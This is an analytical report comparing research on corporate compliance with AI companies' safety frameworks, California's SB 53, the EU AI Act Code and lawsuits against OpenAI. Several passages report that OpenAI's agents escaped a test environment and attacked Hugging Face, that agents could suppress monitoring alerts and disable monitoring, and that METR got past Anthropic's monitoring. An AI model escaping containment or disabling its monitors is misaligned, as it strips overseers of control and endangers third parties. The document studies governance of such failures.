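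*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006), an earlier study of 708 workplaces, compared several kinds of diversity programme. According to Krieger and colleagues, it found that common measures such as diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little for women and minorities, while arrangements that held employers accountable for tangible goals increased their numbers in management. Their example is an agreement with the federal office that oversees contractors, with targets and timetables for hiring or promotion. Under such an agreement, managers know what has to change and by when, and an official outside the company will review the result.

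Dobbin writes that symbolic measures persist because of "evidence that they work in court". An employer that cares mainly about lawsuits has no reason to find out whether its training works, and may prefer not to know, since a poor result could help a plaintiff. Companies will therefore tend to keep whichever procedures a court or regulator rewards. In the 1970s the federal government set and enforced standards for its contractors, until the Reagan administration gutted the system.

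### Why privacy officers had more influence

According to *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), vague law had a better effect on corporate privacy than specific law. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. At the time, the United States had no general privacy statute for business, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relied largely on its broad power to act against "unfair" or "deceptive" practices.

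Privacy officers said this loose wording helped them. Because nobody could be certain which practice the FTC would challenge next, executives needed someone to anticipate what customers would find unacceptable. That required a senior person with judgment who could take part in product decisions before launch, whereas a junior lawyer with a checklist could have handled a detailed rule. State laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches also helped, because they turned privacy failures into bad publicity.

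Their later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), compared five countries. Privacy officers in Germany and the United States were the most deeply involved in business decisions, although the two countries' laws were very different. In the other three countries, privacy officers' work focused more on paperwork, especially where regulators concentrated on filings.

The difference from employment law may come from how the vague wording was interpreted. Judges in discrimination cases increasingly accepted a known set of structures, so an employer could adopt them and give compliance no further thought. The FTC's expectations kept changing, so a company that met them one year could not be sure of meeting them the next. Uncertainty helps a compliance officer as long as the regulator seems likely to act. If it never does, executives will eventually learn that they can ignore her without consequences.

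The study's main weakness is that it relied on leading privacy officers, who probably had more influence than most and may have overestimated how far colleagues followed their advice. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman therefore interviewed people who were supposed to follow that advice, including engineers, designers and lawyers in the technology industry. He found that the leading officers' ambitious view of privacy had seldom reached the people building products. Engineers tended to think of privacy as security or as giving users notice, and made many of the relevant decisions with little help from privacy staff.

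In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman applies Edelman's theory to privacy law. He argues that policies, training sessions, impact assessments and compliance records had become substitutes for protecting people's data, and that regulators had contributed to this by accepting them. For instance, FTC settlements required regular outside assessments of a company's privacy programme, but assessors could rely heavily on what the company's management told them.

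Both accounts could be accurate, even about the same company. A privacy officer may persuade the chief executive to cancel a risky product but never see hundreds of smaller choices about data. Neither Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews nor Waldman's can establish how common such successes and failures are. Picking product decisions and tracing who made them would settle the question for a given company. Because an interview with the head of safety will mostly reveal that person's beliefs, someone assessing an AI company should likewise talk to the engineers who run training jobs.

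### When factories kept their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which facilities followed through after signaling that they would police themselves. The facilities sent this signal by using the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces or waives penalties for companies that discover their own violations, report them promptly and correct them.

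Short and Toffel studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made those commitments under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of compliance.

One explanation for why surveillance helped while threats did not is that a company facing a specific threat promises whatever will make it go away, then loses interest. Frequent inspection has no such end point. It also gives an environmental manager who already wanted the programme a reason her colleagues will accept. Surveillance of competitors matters because a factory that spends money on compliance wants some assurance that its rivals are doing the same.

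Like the employment studies, this one was not a randomized experiment. Regulators may have watched some facilities more closely because of differences that also affected how well those facilities kept their promises. The result still fits Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's finding that employers did better on goals for which an outsider held them to account, and it comes from a field where the harm is easier to measure.

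Short and Toffel found that self-regulation worked best for facilities that already complied fairly well, and worst for those whose conduct most needed to change. They conclude that it can draw on companies' willingness to do the right thing but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. A voluntary framework may therefore be better evidence of how a careful AI company will behave than of how a careless one will, even if both publish the same text.

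### Ethics staff who had to persuade

Technology companies' own ethics teams offer the closest comparison, although they have mostly worked on unfairness and similar harms. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed workers whose job was to bring ethical considerations into product development. They found that the companies' policies, practices and results were decoupled from one another.

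The workers had to press for attention in companies organised around launches. To act on a concern raised two weeks before a release, a product team has to give up a definite release date to avoid a harm that may not happen. Ethics was also hard to express in the metrics companies used to set goals and reward staff, so a product manager who fixed an ethical problem might get no credit for it at her next review.

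The limited leverage these workers had came largely from knowing the products and the people building them. An engineer who trusts an ethics specialist may tell her about a feature early enough to change it. Frequent reorganisations broke these relationships, and specialists had to start again with new teams. Raising a concern also depended on an individual being willing to be unpopular, which made it a personal risk, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds.

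The study draws on the ethics workers' own accounts, and product managers might describe some of the same objections as vague or late. Even if the objections were vague or late, a company that wanted better ones could have involved the ethics workers earlier. AI safety teams have some advantages. They can point to a capability threshold, which is a number or at least a definition, and at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve a release. But a safety researcher who notices a problem outside the tested categories is in much the same position as the ethics workers, and may also have to rely on whoever will listen.

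### The conditions the studies share, and where they disagree

No study compared companies that differed in only one of these conditions, so the table gives a reasoned judgment about the evidence, not a measured effect.

| Condition | Evidence that it helps | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop or change work | Ali and colleagues' ethics workers struggled without it; Bamberger and Mulligan's officers influenced decisions before launch | No study tested a formal veto |
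| Independence from the product team | Workers in Ali and colleagues' study took personal risks by objecting | Staff who are too far away do not hear about problems |
| Professional networks | They spread procedures quickly, as Edelman found | They can spread procedures that do not work |
| Management support | Bamberger and Mulligan's officers had access to senior executives | Executives may support the office but not the delays it asks for |
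| Credible outside enforcement | Short and Toffel; Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly | Enforcers may check the procedure instead of the conduct |

Asked what makes internal procedures effective, practitioners would probably name the authority to stop work first, but the studies support this only indirectly. Unlike a power to advise, a veto may also lead product teams to stop sharing their plans with the person who holds it. The Responsible Scaling Officer's approval would be most useful if the officer were also involved earlier in the work, so that a refusal did not come as a surprise.

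The studies offer conflicting evidence on how independent compliance staff should be. Privacy officers gained influence by working closely with business units and presenting privacy as part of a good product. The complaint handlers Edelman studied were also close to management, and came to see legal claims as management problems. Working closely with the business gives staff more information, but also makes them reluctant to disappoint their colleagues. A company can reduce this conflict by placing safety staff with the engineers but giving them a separate reporting line. The METR employees embedded at Anthropic are more independent still, because another organisation employs them.

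Professional networks spread practices whether or not they work. Personnel managers spread grievance procedures before anyone had good evidence of their effects, and Dobbin and Kalev's results came decades later. AI safety staff also change employers, attend the same meetings and read each other's frameworks, which is one reason the frameworks look alike. If a practice such as the safety case becomes standard before anyone has compared its conclusions with later events, companies may find it hard to abandon. Networks would do more good by sharing information about failures, such as how METR got past Anthropic's monitoring.

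Management support is the hardest condition to judge from outside because executives nearly always express it. It is easier to see in what they give up. For example, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of support than a statement that safety comes first.

Outside enforcement has the best evidence behind it, but its effect depends on what the enforcer examines. Federal pressure on contractors made them adopt grievance procedures sooner, and the courts then rewarded employers simply for having them. In the more successful cases, an outsider looked at something closer to the result, such as how many women an employer had promoted or whether a factory was breaking its permit. Companies tend to supply what the enforcer examines, so an AI regulator that checks only for a framework and a responsible officer is likely to get only those.

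### How far the comparison reaches

Employers could not amend Title VII, but AI companies mostly wrote their own frameworks and can change them. Edelman's theory therefore fits voluntary frameworks only loosely. She described, in part, how a public rule lost its force inside private organisations, whereas a company that weakens its own promise may do so openly.

There are few past cases of catastrophic harm to learn from. Dobbin and Kalev could compare hundreds of companies because women join and leave management every year. Researchers cannot test a safety framework by counting catastrophes, and a company that has avoided one may have been careful or lucky. Only about a dozen companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, far too few for the statistical methods used in the employment and environmental studies, even if they all opened their records.

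Researchers can study smaller events that might have led to a disaster, such as models that left a sandbox, monitoring that was off, or classifiers that missed a category of request. These events are an imperfect substitute because a company with good monitoring will find more of them. A low count, like an empty reporting channel, is therefore not reassuring. The share of incidents that a company detected itself, and how quickly it did so, would be more informative. OpenAI did badly by that measure in July 2026, since it says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face.

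AI companies should be easier to check than employers in one respect. Discrimination cases often depend on what a manager was thinking, and judges deferred most when they had to decide something they could not see. Many of the duties in a safety framework leave traces in computer logs, so a reviewer with access to those logs can check what the company did instead of inferring it from the existence of a safety committee. But logs cannot show whether the remaining risk is low enough, and a reviewer who has to judge that will be tempted, as the judges were, to trust a company because its procedures look sound.

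## How laws and regulators change what the commitments mean

People judging whether a company's remaining risk is acceptable can rely less on appearances if they can demand its records and penalise it for breaking its own rules. Until recently, no outsider had that power over AI safety frameworks. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, created some of that power by legally requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks.

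### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the act, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, reviews safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, uses outside assessors and protects model weights. The act sets no minimum standard for most of these, so even a lax company can satisfy the duty to publish, but every large developer must then follow the framework it wrote.

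Several other duties create regular work for compliance staff:

- When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. Its own framework explains how it decides that a modification is substantial.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use. The public cannot see these summaries.
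- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework.

A large developer that breaks its framework, misleads the public about it, or fails to publish or report what the act requires faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project can complain about a developer but cannot take it to court under the act. The act also doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company left monitoring off for ten models, a court would have to decide whether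 it had broken its framework once or ten times.

Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, protected reasonable statements made in good faith, and limited some incident categories to incidents that cause harm.

Under that last amendment, loss of control now counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The act defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The July attack on Hugging Face was one of the best-known losses of control of the year, but it apparently injured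 nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under SB 53.

### When a company's own sentence becomes the legal standard

Suppose a developer's draft framework reads, "We monitor all use of our most capable models by AI agents inside the company and respond promptly to alerts." The safety engineer who wrote it meant to describe a system she had built, but the company's lawyer sees a promise the state can enforce and asks what "all", "most capable" and "promptly" mean. The engineer then admits that one research cluster keeps its logs in a format the monitors can't read.

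The company can connect that cluster before it publishes, which closes a gap in its safety, or it can delete the word "all", which is usually quicker but only reduces its legal risk. Much of the argument about whether law improves these procedures is about which option companies choose in meetings like this one.

The lawyer also has to consider what happens if the sentence is wrong. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for statements but none for failing to follow the framework. If the engineer reasonably relied on a dashboard that omitted the cluster, the company might escape liability for saying that it monitored everything, but it would still have failed to do so. The same distinction matters in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably misread its own framework, that could excuse its statement that it had complied, but would not obviously excuse a failure to comply.

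A compliance team can prepare for this by keeping a register that lists each promise in the framework, the employee responsible for it, and the record that would prove the company kept it. The register should also include descriptions of current practice, because readers will take them as promises. SB 53 lets a developer redact public documents for trade secrets, security and similar reasons, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those reasons permit. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator may later read it.

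Safety staff still have to help with this interpretation. A lawyer can see that "promptly" is vague, but she may not know that a model could do serious damage in ten minutes. If she sets the limit at one business day, the company may comply with its framework and still be unable to contain an attack.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The Frontier Compliance Framework, which contains this explanation, differs in several ways from Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

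| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" | Plain meaning, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | Handles statutory definitions such as SB 53's: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
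| Main contents | Risk Reports, a roadmap of safety goals, external review, duties of named officers | Tiers of capability, safeguards, protection of model weights, response to incidents |
| Record of changes | Changelog, and a marked-up comparison for each recent revision | Itemised changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier texts |
| Who can enforce it | Anthropic's board; the state only through other laws | California's Attorney General, under SB 53 |

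SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers much smaller harms than the RSP's. A model acting without human oversight could, for example, attack a hospital network and cause $2 billion in damage. SB 53 would treat the risk of such an attack as catastrophic, but the RSP probably would not, because Anthropic now has in mind threats to humanity or to global systems. The attack would also have fallen short of Anthropic's threshold for a catastrophe in the first RSP, from 2023, which was thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

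Automated AI research is the opposite case. It is central to the RSP, but Anthropic does not list it among the risks its compliance framework covers. So when the company declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, the measures it had promised in response were mostly in the RSP, which is voluntary. These include ambitious security projects and central logging of all critical AI development work. Anthropic calls goals in its safety roadmap "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade its progress publicly.

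Separating the voluntary policy from the legally required document has practical advantages. Anthropic wants the RSP to be short and focused on the risks it considers most important, and the many details regulators require would obscure those risks. A company may also be willing to set a bold goal if missing it does not break the law. The disadvantage is that the company decides which promises the state can enforce under SB 53, and can move a burdensome one into the voluntary text.

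A prosecutor might not accept that the RSP is separate from the framework SB 53 requires. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which could describe parts of the RSP. Anthropic would answer that the act requires one framework and that it has identified that document. No court has settled this. Even if Anthropic is right, the act bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. Anthropic may therefore be free to change the RSP, but it would risk breaking the law if it claimed to follow the RSP when it didn't.

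### What other laws and agreements add

The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice specifies one way to fulfil them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duties.

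The Code governs a company's decisions more closely than SB 53 does. Signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk and explain how they use them (quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025). Stelling and colleagues found company frameworks weakest in this area. Signatories must then base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether the risk is acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). Safeguards must cover the model's entire lifecycle (quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025), so a company can't leave them until release.

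METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates the resulting work for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. The developer runs lighter tests each time a model's effective computing power doubles, after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. It repeats the full assessment at least every six months for its most capable released models, with some exceptions. One cyber threshold applies when a model can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Staff could follow these rules and an auditor could check them. METR warns that it does not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

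The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these developers since August 2026. It can demand documents, carry out its own evaluation of a model, require safeguards and restrict a model's availability. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and their reports on individual models, so officials can question a weak argument without waiting for an incident.

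New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul described the agreed version as building on California's law and creating an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that operates in both states will probably design its incident procedure around New York's shorter 72-hour deadline, so it will need someone with the authority to decide, even over a weekend, that an event qualifies as an incident.

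Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits. An auditor needs something definite to check, so a company preparing for an audit has to link its general promises to logs, approvals and test records. But an audit limited to procedure, much like the yearly review in Anthropic's RSP, would not cover whether the company's judgments were sound.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern those who audit or certify AI developers and their systems. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and letting the public report auditors' misconduct. An early version of SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in some injury lawsuits. This defence would give developers a strong reason to invite inspection. But it resembles the defence American employers gained by having complaint procedures, and it could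 protect unsafe conduct in the same way if courts accepted the certificate without asking what the certifier had examined.

In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to similar measures on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the agreement is nonbinding. It may still help a compliance officer get the board's attention, since her chief executive has publicly endorsed the idea, but she couldn't use it to make him release a budget or delay a launch.

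### Enforcement to date

Before SB 53 took effect, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Enforcers need such staff because a lawyer alone would struggle to tell whether a gap in a company's logs was an ordinary technical fault or a broken commitment.

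Yet the main case so far, Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI, relies on older laws and does not seek penalties under SB 53. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The older laws have advantages for the state. SB 53 provides for a fine but does not mention a court order to change how a company works. Under the older laws, Bonta is asking for such an order and for any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also doesn't have to prove what OpenAI's framework required, so he can avoid an argument over ambiguous wording. SB 53 could still become relevant, because a business practice that violates another law can count as unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law.

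The state requests $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant. The state may count violations differently, because it also alleges misleading statements. Still, a court order could easily burden OpenAI more than the penalties. If a judge required monitoring during every high-risk test, for example, OpenAI could not drop that requirement by publishing a new framework.

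In the lawsuit, Bonta also treats general reassurances as claims a company must be able to support. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the testing environment was flawed. A safety team therefore needs to check blog posts and interviews as well as the framework.

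Safety staff's warnings can also become evidence. NPR reports that, after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If a researcher recommended such monitoring in writing and a manager rejected the advice, the document would help the state show that the danger was foreseeable. This should make managers more careful about rejecting advice. It may also lead lawyers to tell researchers to raise concerns by phone, so that the next reviewer has no record of them.

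Voluntary disclosure carries a similar risk. According to the Associated Press, the state cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that investigated less or published less would have given the state less to quote. Unlike the environmental policy that Short and Toffel studied, SB 53 does not explicitly reduce penalties for companies that find and report their own breaches. Reducing penalties for companies that also fix the problem would make disclosure less risky.

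Other authorities are relying on general powers. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under laws on deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, among others, and requested up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. Reuters reported in September that a Federal Trade Commission official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic.

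None of the main accounts of Bonta's lawsuit mentions a company that has paid a penalty for breaking its framework, so it is still unknown how much force SB 53's central duty has in practice.

### Whether legal pressure gives procedures substance

The first argument for legal pressure is that it gives compliance staff more standing. The engineer who wants time to connect the unmonitored cluster can now point to a law as well as a safety concern, and her company's lawyer has reason to support her. The $1 million fine is modest, at 0.2% of the smallest annual revenue that makes a developer "large" under SB 53. A subpoena, a court order or a public finding that the company misled people could cost it much more, and the European fines are far larger.

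Law can also replace a loosely worded aim with a deadline. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework from before SB 53, in which the company would "aim to share relevant information" with authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company could decide whether and when to share. SB 53 requires it to report covered incidents within 15 days. The legal duty is firmer but narrower in one respect, because Google's wording applied to dangerous models before any incident had occurred.

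But companies may instead respond by promising less. Because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its framework and sets few minimum standards for the contents, vague wording is safest for the company. An enforcer can check a promise to investigate every alert within 30 minutes much more easily than a promise to investigate alerts "as appropriate". Lawyers who understand this will advise against including numbers unless a regulator requires them, as the Code of Practice does for risk thresholds.

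Another worry is that governments will adopt the companies' own procedures as the standard, as Edelman described in employment law. SB 53 shows signs of this. The legislature's findings describe publishing frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established. The law requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and lets them meet the duty to report on new models with a system card, a format companies already had.

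Some of these practices come from the Frontier Model Forum, which the companies founded. In its statement on the Code of Practice, Anthropic, a founding member, describes the Forum as having a "critical role" in establishing common safety practices and evaluation standards. Borrowing these practices is reasonable when the companies have most of the expertise, and a legislature that invented its own tests might choose worse ones. It becomes a problem if a regulator treats a practice as adequate because every company follows it. Bonta has not done this so far in his lawsuit, which challenges what OpenAI allegedly did and gives the company no credit for having a safety committee.

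It is hard to tell from the timing whether the law led to OpenAI's changes. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI ran the July test without monitoring the model, so the law did not prevent that failure. OpenAI then paused work and extended its monitoring before Bonta served his subpoena in October. OpenAI probably made these changes more because of the attack and the publicity than because of enforcement, although executives may also have expected legal trouble.

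### Framework texts before and after January 2026

Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, by dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. We would expect such a change if the law made companies' commitments vaguer. But Anthropic had been loosening the policy since October 2024, and it attributed the February change to competition, not legal risk. The law may still have made the change easier by giving Anthropic a separate compliance document.

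The comparison is less direct for OpenAI, because its Preparedness Framework was still the April 2025 version when the company announced a rewrite in August 2026. OpenAI's new document for regulators is stronger on record-keeping but lacks the automatic halt for Critical models. At both companies, the most drastic promise about stopping work appears, or appeared until the company dropped it, only in a voluntary document.

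The largest study of such revisions supports the suspicion that frameworks get weaker, but it does not isolate the effect of the law. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of material changes, the developer's own account of the revision did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. The figure was 30% when a mention of the general subject was counted as enough.

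Weakened commitments were also harder to spot. Under the strict standard, 70% of them went unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu considers two explanations. Specialists may not know about every change, but that alone would not explain why the gaps favour the company. Or companies may publicise good news more readily than bad, which fits the pattern better.

The figures have some limitations. A language model did the first coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually, and no second person coded the material independently. He also counted commitments as weakened if they became weaker in one respect but stronger in another, which raises the 75% somewhat. His results cover several years of revisions and don't compare those made before January 2026 with those made after.

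Zhu's findings expose a flaw in SB 53. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that the law would ensure companies couldn't abandon their commitments "quietly". The act requires companies to justify a material change, but they can do so in general terms without listing the promises they weakened. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every change, and Anthropic's own documents show why. For its last five revisions of the voluntary RSP, Anthropic published a comparison marking every edit. For the compliance framework, readers have only Anthropic's description of what changed, because the three earlier versions are no longer on the site that hosted them.

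Anthropic can therefore meet the act's deadline for justifying changes while leaving its legal document harder for readers to check than its voluntary one. Publishing every old version would easily correct this, and no law prevents it.

### How an enforcer can look behind the form

The US Justice Department has long had to decide whether a company's compliance programme deserves credit after an employee breaks the law. Under its guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, prosecutors consider whether the programme is well designed, has the resources and authority to function, and works in practice. They use their findings when deciding whether to charge the company, how large a penalty to seek and whether to require an outside monitor.

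Under the second question, they look at whether compliance staff have seniority, access to data and a direct line to the board. They also ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected, which an organisation chart cannot show. For an AI developer, the equivalent question is whether a safety reviewer has ever changed a training run or a release.

OpenAI's handling of the July attack suggests how the Justice Department's test would work, although the department wrote the test for criminal cases and the public record is incomplete.

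| Question | What an enforcer might ask | Evidence from the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Was the programme well designed? | Did monitoring depend on an uncertain estimate of the model's ability? | Monitoring was off because OpenAI had underestimated the model |
| Did staff have resources and authority? | Could researchers who wanted more monitoring insist on it? | OpenAI had not monitored agents in ways its researchers considered important |
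| Did it work in practice? | Did the company notice the problem and fix the cause? | OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, then paused work and extended monitoring |

Prosecutors assess a company's compliance programme both at the time of the offence and when they decide whether to bring charges. It makes sense to assess OpenAI the same way. Its later pauses do not show that its controls were adequate in July, but ignoring them would give companies less reason to improve after a failure. An enforcer would want to test the new controls before giving credit for them, for instance by picking several recent runs and asking for the monitoring records.

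The guidance gives prosecutors questions rather than a score, and they can weigh the answers leniently. They usually apply it after someone has broken the law, which is late if the harm could be catastrophic. But nothing in it is specific to crime, so a state official reading a quarterly summary or an auditor in Illinois could ask the same questions before an incident.

### OpenAI's request for stronger rules

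OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. The company also wanted stricter cybersecurity throughout development.

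The proposal addresses a weakness in SB 53. The law requires a developer to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, but does not prescribe monitoring while a model is being trained or tested, which is when OpenAI's models escaped. A specific duty would also make it harder for lawyers to solve a problem by deleting a word from the framework.

Critics see a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new requirements could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would have to pay for more staff, monitoring and review committees. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025 while arguing for fewer state rules. It wrote to the governor that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary, though he might be expected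 to favour such rules because his company specialises in AI control systems.

The strength of the objection depends largely on who would have to comply. If the new duty applied only to developers that SB 53 already counts as large, start-ups would not face it at first. It would fall on OpenAI's bigger rivals and on companies growing past the revenue limit. If California applied it to every frontier developer, Kimura's concern would be much stronger, though a small company's model can escape from a test as easily as a large company's.

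OpenAI has already built much of this monitoring, which it says required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. Requiring rivals to do the same would help OpenAI commercially. It would also reduce the problem that led Anthropic to stop promising to pause alone, since a careful company falls less far behind when its competitors have to take the same care. Anthropic writes in its RSP that the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry is probably to have third parties judge every relevant developer's safety arguments, without creating unnecessary work for smaller companies.

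In a related proposal to Congress in June 2026, Anthropic argued that a federal law should not override state laws unless it is at least as strong as the strongest measures the company proposes on catastrophic risk. Both companies would benefit from rules they are already equipped to follow, so legislators have good reason to ask smaller developers and independent experts what the rules should contain. The companies' motives matter less if the final text sets a duty that an outsider can measure and gives someone the staff to check compliance.
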